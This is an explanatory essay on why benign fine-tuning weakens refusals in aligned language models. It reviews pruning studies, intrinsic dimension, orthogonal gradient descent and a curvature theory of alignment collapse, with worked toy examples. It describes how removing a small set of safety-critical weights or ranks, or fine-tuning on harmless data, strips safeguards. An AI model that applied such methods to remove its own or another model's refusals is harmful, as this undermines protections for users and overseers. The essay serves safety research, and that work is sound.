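# Are fine-tuning updates orthogonal to safety-critical directions? The argument and the evidence

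## The argument that ordinary fine-tuning should leave refusals alone

A large language model is a neural network that predicts each piece of text from the text before it. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and even a modest open model now has billions of them. Developers first train the network on a vast body of text to produce a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. They then train the base model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which makes it an aligned model. Many users train the aligned model again on their own material, such as customer dialogues or school mathematics. This last stage is called fine-tuning, or benign fine-tuning if the material contains nothing harmful.

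People who fine-tune a model on school mathematics do not intend to change how it responds to requests for help with fraud, and there is a geometric reason to expect no change. If refusals depend on relatively few directions in a space of billions of dimensions, an update unrelated to those directions should have almost no component along them. The mathematics is sound, but many experiments contradict the prediction, so at least one of the argument's premises must be false.

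### Weights, updates and refusals

A model's n weights, listed in a fixed order, form a vector θ, a point in n-dimensional space. Training uses a loss, a number that is large when the model gives low probability to the answers in the training examples. The gradient of the loss is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and each training step moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction. The update, Δθ, is the sum of all the steps in a fine-tuning run, so the fine-tuned model has weights θ + Δθ.

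Two vectors are orthogonal when their inner product (multiply matching entries, then add) is zero. Given any subspace, an update is the sum of its projection, which lies in the subspace, and a remainder orthogonal to the subspace. The share of the update in the subspace is the squared length of the projection divided by the squared length of the whole update. If the share is zero, the update is exactly orthogonal to the subspace.

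Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less computing power and memory because it restricts the update of each weight matrix to a product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a LoRA update of rank 64 has about 520,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in full fine-tuning.

Researchers score refusals in several ways, and the scores are not interchangeable. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, computed it on 100 instructions from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions. They counted an attack as successful whenever the answer lacked stock refusal phrases, so even a garbled answer counted as a success. Other groups use a second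 model to judge the content of the answer. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI prohibit. They gave GPT-4 the policy, the instruction and the model's answer, and had it rate the answer from 1 (harmless) to 5. The harmfulness score is the average rating, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers rated 5.

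### The fact to be explained

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two aligned models from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on popular datasets with no harmful purpose. Refusals weakened in every case after a single pass through the data. Alpaca and Dolly are collections of everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct pairs instructions with images. For Llama-2, they used Meta's recommended settings and updated all the weights.

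| Model | Dataset | Harmfulness score, before → after | Harmfulness rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 1.29 → 2.47 | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 1.25 → 2.11 | 4.5% → 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 1.05 → 1.79 | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 1.05 → 1.61 | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 1.05 → 1.95 | 0% → 18.8% |

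Benign fine-tuning did weaken refusals, but only partly. By comparison, when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples, the harmfulness rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. On Alpaca, a higher learning rate (larger steps) and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, while extra passes through the data did not reliably do so. In both models and on all the benign datasets, refusals weakened more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for the other categories. Qi and colleagues tentatively suggested that the model forgets its earlier training or that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, but they did not test either explanation.

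Newer models show the same effect less uniformly. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to score responses to 520 AdvBench requests from 1 to 5. After full fine-tuning on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, the score of Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct rose from 1.24 to 3.42. The score of LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct rose only from 1.11 to 1.38 after the same training, and with LoRA it stayed at 1.10. A good theory therefore has to allow for benign fine-tuning often weakening refusals and sometimes leaving them unchanged.

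### The premises

Stated in full, the reassuring argument has three premises, which it helps to name.

1. **Few directions.** Small weight changes weaken refusals only along a small number of safety-critical directions. These span a safety subspace of dimension d, far smaller than n. Movement in other directions does little or no harm.
2. **Randomness.** An update learned from an unrelated task has no particular relation to the safety subspace, so it overlaps with that subspace about as much as a randomly chosen direction would.
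3. **Fixed directions.** The safety subspace stays put while training moves the weights.

If all of these hold, the update barely enters the safety subspace, and refusals survive.

This reasoning involves three empirical questions: whether an update is orthogonal to the directions a researcher has chosen, whether it stays orthogonal as training continues, and whether the model still refuses at the end. An experiment may answer one of these without answering the others. In particular, low measured overlap is informative about refusals only if the researcher chose the right directions.

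### Where "few directions" comes from

The usual source for this argument is the pruning study by Wei and colleagues, who looked for the parts of Llama-2-chat models that matter for safety and for little else. They scored every weight twice, once on harmful requests paired with refusals and once on ordinary instructions paired with ordinary answers. Each score estimates, to first order, how much the loss on those examples would change if the weight were zero. They then selected the weights that ranked high on the first score but not on the second. Deleting fewer than 3% of the model's weights, all from this group, pushed the attack success rate close to 1, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 0.5 (the intact 7-billion-weight model scored 0.58).

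A second method worked with ranks, which are directions in a layer's output. It found the directions that carry most of the signal on refusals, set aside the part shared with ordinary answers, and deleted the rest from the model. Deleting fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks in each matrix, about 2.5%, was enough to break the safeguards. In one setting, the attack success rate under normal use reached 0.71 while accuracy stayed at 0.58. The attack success rate passed 0.9 when the researchers also tampered with the prompt or the sampling.

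This result gives the reassuring argument only limited support, because the clean separation between safety and general ability is partly a product of the method, which discards whatever the two have in common. When Wei and colleagues skipped that step and deleted the weights most important for safety, accuracy fell to about 0.35. Deleting the single most safety-relevant rank lowered it to 0.38. The weights that matter most for refusing also seem to be needed for ordinary tasks.

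The other limit is that "few" weights can still be a large number. Three per cent of an 8-billion-weight model is 240 million weights. That is sparse by pruning standards, but the reassuring argument relies on a safety subspace many thousands of times smaller.

Wei and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from sparsity. They proposed that safety is so easy to break because a safeguard that rests on a small part of the network has little redundancy. They also froze the weights with the highest safety scores and trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on a few examples from Alpaca. Because frozen weights don't change, the update was exactly orthogonal to every direction made up of those weights. With 100 training examples, the attack success rate was 0.94 both with nothing frozen and with 48% of the weights frozen, and 0.89 with 67% frozen. Freezing helped noticeably only with ten training examples, where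 the rate fell from 0.53 to 0.23 at the highest level of freezing.

(The figure of 0.94 after 100 Alpaca examples looks irreconcilable with the 16.1% that Qi and colleagues report for the same model after a full pass through Alpaca. The first counts missing refusal phrases and the second counts answers with the worst possible rating, and the training runs differed in length and data. Comparisons within a study are much safer than comparisons between studies.)

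Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning opens new pathways around the frozen safeguards. A defender of the reassuring argument could reply that the wrong weights were frozen, and that the true safety-critical directions ran through the weights still free to change. That may be true, but it would mean that importance scores do not find the safety subspace. The evidence that this subspace is small rests on those scores, so it would lose much of its value.

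### Where "randomness" comes from

The idea that a task occupies only a small part of weight space comes from work on intrinsic dimension. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) introduced the concept with a toy problem: choose 1,000 numbers so that the first hundred sum to 1, the second hundred sum to 2, and so on up to 10. There are ten constraints, so from any solution one can move in 990 independent directions and still have a solution. The intrinsic dimension of the problem is 10, and it would still be 10 if the list were longer but had the same number of constraints.

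The constraints on a neural network can't be counted by hand, so Li and colleagues started from a network's initial weights and let training change them only within a random subspace. They enlarged the subspace until the network reached 90% of normal performance. A network with 199,210 weights needed about 750 dimensions to reach that level at recognizing handwritten digits. Across 20 networks whose sizes varied by a factor of 24, the number of dimensions needed varied by a factor of only 1.33, so the extra weights mostly added directions that the task did not constrain.

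Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the method to language models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They taught RoBERTa-Large to recognise paraphrases at 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning by adjusting only 207 numbers. Larger models tended to need fewer.

This encourages the reassuring argument that if refusing is one more task with a few hundred constraints, a model with billions of weights should have ample room to learn mathematics without violating them. The randomness premise would nearly hold if fine-tuning were confined to a random subspace, as in the experiments. Suppose an 8-billion-weight model were fine-tuned in a random subspace of 200 dimensions. By a standard result on random matrices, even the update that overlapped most with a fixed safety subspace of 1,000 dimensions would have only about 2.6 × 10⁻⁷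 of its squared length there.

Ordinary fine-tuning follows the gradient through the whole parameter space, or through the low-rank matrices that LoRA allows, rather than through a random subspace. The gradient depends on the data and the model. The intrinsic-dimension experiments show that there may be ways to learn a task that leave refusals alone, but they give no reason to think that gradient descent finds one. Neither paper measured refusals. Li and colleagues appeal to the near-orthogonality of high-dimensional random vectors, but those vectors were drawn at random, not produced by training.

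### Where "fixed directions" comes from

Continual learning is the study of networks that learn one task after another. Its main problem is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills as the network learns new ones. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem using the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, computed for each example of the old task. A small step orthogonal to that gradient leaves the output on that example unchanged, to first order. The method stores a collection of these gradients and, during training on the new task, subtracts from each step the part that lies in their span. The remaining step still lowers the new task's loss.

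Two points about the method matter for refusals. First, Farajtabar and colleagues impose orthogonality because training without it does harm. In one test a small network learned to read digits under five random rearrangements of the pixels, one after another. After the fifth, plain gradient descent had left accuracy on the first at 60.6%. With the orthogonal steps it was 79.5%, and a network trained on all the tasks together reached 93.2%. Tasks built from random rearrangements are about as unrelated as tasks with the same format can be, and the plain updates still interfered. (The network had only about 90,000 weights, so the case is suggestive for language models and no more.)

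Second, the method uses old gradients at new weights. Once the old data are gone, nobody can recompute the gradients, so Farajtabar and colleagues treat the stored ones as a good approximation as long as the weights stay close to their old values. They report that large learning rates hurt the method, which they attribute to steps that move the weights too far for the approximation to hold.

Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, showed that the approximation becomes exact in the limit of infinitely wide layers, where a network behaves during training like a linear model and the gradients of its outputs with respect to the weights do not change. (This is called the neural tangent kernel limit, after the table of inner products between these gradients.) They proved that, in this limit, orthogonal steps leave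 the outputs on all stored examples of earlier tasks unchanged. They then tested networks of finite width, where the kernel changes during training, and found that this change made the method more prone to forgetting. The theorem thus makes the fixed-directions premise precise by showing that if the gradients are constant, updates orthogonal to them remain orthogonal throughout training.

Later work often repeats the guarantee without its condition. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) describes the projection as one that "guarantees that the update does not interfere with previously learned directions". In safety research, the premise usually appears as a design choice. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), which studies models that classify requests as harmful or benign, computes a safety subspace once from the original model's activations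 (the internal values that a given input produces) and holds it fixed throughout fine-tuning. *EnchTable* (2025), a method for transferring safety between models, relies on a linear approximation that is valid for infinitesimally small updates, and gives fine-tuning as an example of such updates. These choices may work well enough, but they can't count as evidence that the directions stay fixed, because they assume it.

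### Who holds the argument

Springer and colleagues set out to refute what they call the "prevailing explanation", that "fine-tuning updates should be orthogonal to safety-critical directions". It is hard to find another paper that makes the full argument itself. For the claim that safety is concentrated in a few directions, Springer and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues, who thought this concentration made models fragile. For the claim that unrelated updates are nearly orthogonal, they cite Li and colleagues, who do not discuss safety, and a 2025 workshop paper by Arturi and colleagues on parameter subspaces in misaligned models.

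Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) accept something like the argument's premises but deny its conclusion. In *LSSF*, they report that language models have a low-rank safety subspace that stays stable during fine-tuning and is distinct from general ability. But they also observe that fine-tuning on harmless data can undermine safety, and they use the stable subspace to restore what fine-tuning removed. These views are consistent if real updates enter the subspace more than random ones would.

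In their mathematical analysis, Springer and colleagues call this argument a null model. That is a better term than "explanation", since the argument predicts the opposite of what happens. It describes what we would see if fine-tuning had no special relation to safety, and so gives a baseline for judging a measured overlap.

### What a random update costs

The calculation needs a measure of damage. Let D be a reference distribution of harmful requests paired with ideal refusals. Springer and colleagues define the model's utility as the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to those refusals, and the safety loss Δu as the drop in utility after fine-tuning. They assume that the aligned model already reproduces the reference distribution exactly. The safety loss then equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the aligned and the fine-tuned model, a standard measure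 of how far one probability distribution lies from another. This divergence is zero when the update is zero and can never be negative. It therefore has no slope at the starting point, and for small updates its leading term is quadratic:

Δu ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

Here F is the n × n Fisher information matrix. It is the average of ggᵀ over requests and answers sampled from the model, where g is the gradient of the answer's log-probability. For a direction v of length 1, vᵀFv measures how strongly a small step along v changes the model's output probabilities on harmful requests. This is the curvature of the safety loss along v. The safety subspace is the span of the d eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues, which are the directions of sharpest curvature.

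No real model is exactly optimal, so there is also a first-order term, the inner product of the update with the remaining slope. For a random update, this term averages to zero. Its typical size is the length of the slope times the length of the update, divided by √n, which is too small to change the argument's conclusion.

Now let the update point in a random direction. Take g to be a vector of length 1, with every direction equally likely. Its squared entries add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, which must be 1/n. The first d entries together therefore hold an average squared length of d/n. Since no direction is special, the same is true of any fixed d-dimensional subspace:

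expected share in a d-dimensional subspace = d/n

The share for any one random direction is also likely to be close to this average. Springer and colleagues show that the probability of it differing from d/n by more than a given percentage shrinks exponentially as d grows. With d = 1,000, the share typically varies by 4 or 5% from one random direction to the next. For a random update of length η, the expected safety loss is η²/(2n) times the trace of F, which is the sum of its eigenvalues.

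Suppose a model has n = 8 billion weights and a safety subspace of d = 1,000 dimensions. The curvature, invented for illustration, is 100 along each of those dimensions and zero elsewhere. The table compares two updates of length 1.

| Update | Share in the safety subspace | Length of the projection | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% of squared length in the safety subspace | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

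A loss of 6 × 10⁻⁶ is undetectable, but a loss of 0.5 means the geometric mean probability of the ideal refusal falls to about 61% of its former value. That is a substantial change, though it does not convert directly into an attack success rate, because the drop may be spread thinly over all requests or concentrated in a few.

The second update is also nearly orthogonal to the safety subspace by ordinary standards. The angle between them is 84 degrees, and 99% of the update's squared length lies outside the subspace. Yet it does 80,000 times as much damage as the random update. Calling an update "nearly orthogonal" therefore means little unless we compare its overlap with d/n.

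Suppose the model grows to 80 billion weights while the safety subspace keeps its size and curvature. The damage from the random update falls to a tenth of what it was. The damage from the update with a 1% share stays at 0.5, because it does not depend on the number of weights. High dimension protects refusals only from updates that behave like random ones, so the argument depends on the premise that fine-tuning updates do.

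In this model, an update of length 1 typically changes each weight by about 10⁻⁵. The damage to refusals grows with the square of the length, so a random update ten times as long would do 6 × 10⁻⁴ of damage, which is still negligible.

The proof by Springer and colleagues includes a term for the largest curvature eigenvalue outside the safety subspace, which they drop from the theorem's headline formula on the assumption that it is negligible. In the example above, that eigenvalue would have to be well below 10⁻⁵ for their bound to keep its stated form. The average safety loss is less sensitive to this curvature. If every direction outside the subspace had a curvature of 10⁻⁴, a random update of length 1 would still increase the safety loss by only about 6 × 10⁻⁵ on average.

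The choice of d = 1,000 matters more. If the safety subspace were the safety-critical weights of Wei and colleagues, d/n would be 0.03, and a random update would have a larger share there than the damaging update in the table. The rank version gives a similar result, since 100 of 4,096 output directions capture about 2.4% of a random update to the matrix. The bound that Springer and colleagues use to connect low-rank structure in activations to a layer's Fisher matrix has the same form. If r of 4,096 dimensions are safety-relevant, the Fisher matrix can have up to r/4,096 of its full rank. These percentages can't be converted directly into a safety loss, because curvature of 100 across hundreds of millions of directions is not plausible. But they do show that the pruning results cannot justify the tiny ratio in the example. That ratio requires a much more concentrated Fisher matrix, and the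 concentration would have to be measured.

### Why a task update is not a random direction

Springer and colleagues name two idealisations in the null model, random updates and a Fisher matrix that never changes, and hold that both fail in practice. The failure of randomness is visible in the form of the gradient itself. Consider one linear layer with input activations v, and let δ be the error signal that training sends back to the layer's output. For one example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's weights is the matrix δvᵀ. The inner product of two such gradients, one from a mathematics problem and one from a harmful request, is then

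(δ₁ · δ₂) × (v₁ · v₂)

The overlap between the two examples is the similarity of their error signals times the similarity of their inputs to the layer. A mathematics problem and a request for help with fraud are both instructions in English, set in the same chat format and processed by the same earlier layers, so their activations should have a good deal in common. Two random vectors of several thousand entries, by contrast, would have almost no similarity. The error signals may also be similar, for instance if both push the model towards starting the answer at once. A component shared by thousands of training examples adds up, while independent random directions would largely cancel.

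Measurements by Wei and colleagues are consistent with this account. In each layer, they compared the 5% of weights most important for safety with the 5% most important for ordinary instructions. The two sets overlapped heavily in some layers, and they overlapped more in the attention layers (which move information between positions in the text) than in the feed-forward layers between them. Training on ordinary instruction-following will tend to change the weights important for it, and some of those weights also support refusals.

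The same formula shows how an update could avoid the safety subspace for a better reason than chance. If either factor is zero, the two examples do not interfere, whatever the dimension, and some tasks may come close to that. Updates for such a task would start out orthogonal to the safety-critical directions, but they may not stay orthogonal, because the curvature of the task's loss can turn later steps toward directions that the first step avoided.

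## How curvature can turn an orthogonal update toward safety directions

Springer and colleagues attribute lost refusals to later fine-tuning steps turning toward safety directions. Once the weights move, the gradient of the training loss changes, and the loss may begin to slope along a direction where it was flat at the start. The mechanism is sound, and an example with two weights is enough to show it. It is less clear whether this mechanism explains what happens in language models, and which safeguards it defeats.

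### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, x and y, both zero when fine-tuning begins. Refusals depend on y alone. The safety loss is 50y², so its curvature is 100 along y and zero along x. The loss on the new task is

L(x, y) = −x + bxy + cx²/2

Raising x stands for learning the task, and the first term lowers the loss as x grows. The last term makes that benefit taper off. The middle term couples the two weights, so once x has grown, lowering y also reduces the loss. The strength of this effect depends on b.

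The gradient of L is (−1 + by + cx, bx), which at the start equals (−1, 0). It has no y component, so it is orthogonal to the safety direction. The first training step increases x and leaves y unchanged. Because x is now positive, the gradient has a y component of bx, so the second step lowers y slightly and the third lowers it more.

If the steps are very small, the weights follow a smooth path called the gradient flow. Time t along this path is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Early on, x grows at a rate close to 1, so x ≈ t. The other weight then falls at a rate of about bt, which adds up to

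y(t) ≈ −bt²/2

The safety loss is therefore about 100b²t⁴/8. For b = 0.5, this is 0.0003 at t = 0.1 and 0.005 at t = 0.2, so doubling the training time multiplies the loss by sixteen. The constant c does not appear, because at this order it only slows the movement along x.

At t = 0.1, about 0.06% of the update's squared length lies along y. If x and y were two of 8 billion weights, and y were the only safety-critical direction, that would be about five million times the share expected along y for a random update.

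### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer and colleagues generalise this to any number of weights. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the aligned model's weights, H the matrix of that loss's second derivatives, and P the projection onto the safety subspace. Along the gradient flow, the update after time t is

Δθ(t) = −t g + (t²/2) H g + O(t³)

where O(t³) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as t³ when t is small. The vector Hg describes how the gradient changes as the weights move along it. It plays the part of acceleration, with −g as the initial velocity.

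This expansion separates two regimes. In the first-order regime, the gradient has a substantial component in the safety subspace from the start, so the safety part of the update grows in proportion to t and the safety loss in proportion to t². Springer and colleagues consider this case more trivial and concentrate on the second-order regime, in which Pg is close to zero and the safety part of the update comes mainly from the acceleration.

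Their Alignment Instability Condition lists three properties that put a model and a task in the second-order regime. It uses the Fisher matrix F of the safety loss, a dimension d, and three numbers λ, ε and γ.

1. Low-rank sensitivity: the d largest eigenvalues of F are each at least λ, and all the others together add up to at most ε.
2. Initial orthogonality: the part of the first gradient in the safety subspace is no longer than ε.
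3. Curvature coupling: the vector F^(1/2)PHg has a length of at least γ.

The factor F^(1/2) in the third property multiplies a vector's component along each direction by the square root of the curvature in that direction. To leading order, the safety loss from moving the weights by a vector is half the squared length of the vector after this weighting. In the two-weight example, d is 1, λ is 100 and ε is zero. The acceleration Hg is (−c, −b), so γ is √100 × 0.5 = 5.

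Two theorems follow from these properties. The first (Theorem 6.1) gives a lower bound on the safety loss when an update moves into the safety subspace. Springer and colleagues write the update as a weighted sum of eigenvectors of F. Each eigenvector in the safety subspace adds at least λ/2 times its squared coefficient to the loss, and the others add zero or more. The safety loss is therefore at least (λ/2)‖PΔθ‖², minus an error of order ‖Δθ‖³.

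The second (Theorem 6.2) shows that the update does enter. Its proof applies F^(1/2)P to the expansion above. The acceleration contributes a length of at least γt²/2, and the initial gradient can cancel only a limited amount of it:

‖F^(1/2)PΔθ(t)‖ ≥ γt²/2 − εt − O(t³)

Squaring a distance that grows as t² gives a loss that grows as t⁴, which is the "quartic" law in their Corollary 6.3.

### Checking the formulas

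The corollary gives the growth of the safety loss as λγ²t⁴, up to a constant. This counts the curvature twice, since γ already contains the factor F^(1/2). In the example, half the square of γt²/2 is γ²t⁴/8, or 3.125t⁴, which matches the direct calculation. Multiplying by λ again would make the result a hundred times too large. An unspecified constant cannot correct this, because doubling the safety curvature doubles the true loss but quadruples λγ².

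The appendix proof in Springer and colleagues gives γ²t⁴, without the extra factor of λ. Their introduction uses γ for the drift before weighting by curvature, which would make λγ²t⁴ correct. The paper seems to mix the two definitions, but both expressions are proportional to t⁴.

The other slip affects when the theorem begins to apply. As printed, the lower bound on drift is positive only once t exceeds 2ε/γ (ignoring the third-order term), so the theorem doesn't guarantee any drift before then. But the initial gradient must also be weighted by curvature, and the appendix replaces the main text's ε with √λmax·ε, where λmax is the largest eigenvalue of F. The waiting time is therefore longer by a factor of √λmax.

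Suppose the first gradient in the example pushes y upward at a rate of 0.01, against the later drift. The path rises, then returns to y ≈ 0 at t = 0.04. The appendix's bound is correctly zero then, but the main text's version would put the curvature-weighted distance at 0.0036 or more.

### A fourth power starts slowly

Springer and colleagues use the law to explain sudden failures, and write that trajectories leave the safe region "faster than first-order analysis would predict". This is true if the first-order analysis predicts no damage at all, but curvature acts more slowly than a small initial overlap. The table compares the coupling in the example (b = 0.5, c = 0) with a different task that has no coupling but whose first gradient has 1% of its squared length along y.

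| Time t | Safety loss, coupling only | Safety loss, 1% initial overlap only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.32 |

The overlap does more damage until t = 0.4, and the coupling does more afterwards. The second-order regime therefore predicts a period of little change followed by a steep decline. Springer and colleagues cite, among other evidence, reports that refusals drop sharply within five gradient steps. A drop that early fits an initial overlap at least as well as it fits the coupling.

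The law is also only a lower bound. A small initial overlap, or slight curvature outside the safety subspace, adds a term in t² that dominates at the beginning. A plot of safety loss against training time would show a clean fourth power only if the first gradient were almost perfectly orthogonal. Springer and colleagues do not report such a plot. They measure the overlap of finished updates, which cannot show whether a task overlapped from the start or began to overlap later.

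This doesn't settle whether ordinary fine-tuning starts out orthogonal to safety directions. Some initial overlap is likely, because harmful and harmless requests have much in common. The second-order theory matters most for tasks where a check at the start of fine-tuning finds no overlap.

### Which safeguards the drift defeats

The theory is a good argument against checking orthogonality only once, at the start of training. As the example shows, a developer can find that the first gradient is orthogonal to the safety subspace, train as usual, and still weaken refusals. Filtering the training data by gradients computed at the starting weights can fail in the same way.

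Springer and colleagues extend the criticism to methods that project updates away from the safety subspace, which they describe as addressing "only the initial snapshot". This criticism needs qualifying, because projecting at every step fully prevents the drift described by Theorem 6.2 if the safety subspace is fixed. In the example, if training removes the y part of every step, y never moves and the safety loss stays at zero, even though the coupling is as strong as before. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes plain gradient flow with no projection.

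Repeated projection can fail if the subspace moves. If the safety loss in the example is instead 50(y + kx²)², the weights with zero safety loss form a curved valley floor, y = −kx². At the start, the floor runs along the x axis and y is the safety-critical direction, as before. Further along, the floor bends, so the safety-critical direction tilts too. The table gives the leading term of the safety loss for three valleys and three ways of training, again with b = 0.5.

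| Training method | Straight valley (k = 0) | Valley bends with the path (k = 0.25) | Valley bends away (k = −0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 3.125t⁴ | no t⁴ term | 12.5t⁴ |
| Remove the original safety direction at every step | 0 | 3.125t⁴ | 3.125t⁴ |
| Remove the current safety direction at every step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Using an outdated direction removes three-quarters of the damage in the last column. In the middle column, it causes damage that plain training avoids, because it stops the weights from following the valley. Recomputing the direction solves the problem in every case, but doing so at every step would take a lot of compute in a large model.

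The middle column also shows a gap in the theory. All three properties of the Alignment Instability Condition hold there, with γ = 5 and ε = 0, but the safety loss has no t⁴ term. The example is valid, since a model that outputs a number with unit Gaussian noise around 10(y + kx²) has exactly this safety loss. The gap comes from the first theorem's error term, which is of order ‖Δθ‖³. Because the whole update grows in proportion to t, the error can be of order t³, which is larger than the t⁴ term for small t. The fourth-power lower bound therefore does not follow from the two theorems as stated.

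An appendix to the paper allows the safety subspace to move. Springer and colleagues assume that the Fisher matrix changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance travelled, and use the Davis–Kahan theorem to bound how far the subspace can rotate. Allowing for this rotation subtracts ρt² from the bound on drift. The constant ρ is large if the Fisher matrix changes quickly or if the gap between the dth eigenvalue and the next is small.

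The ρt² term is of the same order as the drift, and fast enough rotation of the subspace cancels the bound, although the main text describes the effect as "constant-factor and lower-order corrections". The paper therefore requires γ to exceed ρ, but its inequality needs γ to exceed 2ρ. The appendix gives conditions under which drift persists as the subspace moves. It does not analyse training with repeated projection, so the case against that defence depends on how fast real safety subspaces rotate.

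### How far a local result reaches

Even with the gap repaired, the theorems would describe only the beginning of training. They would show that the drift occurs up to some time t₀, but they don't specify t₀, which for a language model could be one step or a thousand.

Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, show that accurate local measurements can still fail badly at predicting forgetting over a whole training run. They fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 14 billion weights with LoRA and studied when the models forgot particular facts. For each fact they tracked the margin, which is the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and its most likely alternative. They nudged the weights along eight directions, replayed the training and recorded how the margins changed. These measurements predicted the effect of new nudges with correlations between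 0.974 and 0.998, but all five preregistered predictions of forgetting based on them failed.

One reason was that forgetting a single fact in the smallest model took a weight change about 18 times larger than any at which Su and Zhang had validated their measurements. They also prove that two systems can agree near the starting point, in every derivative up to any chosen order, and still differ arbitrarily in the probability of a later event. The coupling γ is one such local quantity, so knowing it exactly would not be enough to determine whether the model refuses at the end of a long training run.

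Su and Zhang's other result is relevant to the assumption of fixed directions. They derived a bound on the probability of forgetting, then simplified it by assuming that each margin's sensitivity to the weights stays constant during training. The simplified bound failed in 14 of 112 experimental conditions. For all 34 facts involved, the change in sensitivity was at least as large as the fact's initial distance from being forgotten. Most facts with such large changes survived, however, so the change seems necessary for failure but not sufficient. The experiments tested facts rather than refusals, but a refusal that the model only narrowly prefers could be vulnerable in the same way.

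Gradient flow is also an idealisation of how people train. Most fine-tuning of language models uses Adam or a close relative, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same amount, and the gradient determines only whether each weight goes up or down. For example, a gradient of (3, 1) is orthogonal to a safety direction proportional to (1, −3). Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1), so the optimiser puts a fifth of the step's squared length along the safety direction, even without curvature.

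The most direct test would be to measure γ. Springer and colleagues recommend that practitioners estimate γ before training, but they did not do so themselves because they considered estimating second-order curvature computationally prohibitive. It may take less computation than they suggest, because the estimate does not require the full matrix H. The vector Hg is roughly the difference between the gradients at two nearby points on the training path, divided by the step between them. If the first property holds, averaging the squared inner product of Hg with the gradients of sampled refusals gives approximately γ². Noise and limited numerical precision could make the estimate inaccurate.

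The claim has since been worded more modestly. In February 2026, Springer and colleagues called the loss of alignment "structurally inevitable" under their condition and described fragility as an intrinsic property of gradient descent. In a June 2026 abstract of the same theory, the same three properties are "sufficient to guarantee degradation" and identify conditions under which static first-order protection "can fail". That abstract is listed, apparently by mistake, under the title of a different work by four of the same researchers, *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* by Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026).

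The mathematics supports "can fail", but "sufficient to guarantee" is still too strong for the February definition, because the curved valley satisfies all three properties without the predicted loss. The condition would also have to limit how fast the subspace rotates.

### Evidence from trained models

This theory involves two different curvatures. The curvature of the safety loss determines how much a given movement degrades safety, and the curvature of the new task's loss determines whether the path bends toward the safety subspace. Experiments often provide evidence about only one of them.

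There is good evidence that curvature affects how much damage an update does. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) derives the same kind of formula for the loss on pretraining data, in which forgetting from small updates depends on the squared distance moved and the curvature along the direction of movement. *The Geometry of Forgetting*, by Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, applies the quadratic Fisher formula to alignment. In experiments with LLaMA-3-8B on 30 tasks, the formula's predictions accounted for 99.1% of the variation in measured degradation. That would be a remarkable fit, but it concerns the damage an update does, not how the update came to overlap with safety directions.

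Batra and colleagues also derive a quadratic law for how alignment erodes over successive adaptations, whereas Springer and colleagues derive a fourth-power law. The two are compatible because the powers apply to different quantities. If every adaptation pushes the weights equally far in the same safety-critical direction, ten adaptations do a hundred times the damage of one, even if the path of the updates doesn't bend.

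*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, comes closer to separating first-order from second-order effects. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights, on narrow data mixed with varying amounts of pretraining data. They then trained it on pretraining data alone, and the fine-tuned behaviour disappeared. They split each step's effect on the fine-tuning loss into a first-order term, which reflects conflict between gradients, and a second-order term, which reflects curvature along the direction in which the later training moved the weights. The more concentrated the fine-tuning data was, the more the second-order term mattered. They conclude that curvature can erase a learned behaviour even when the gradients do not conflict.

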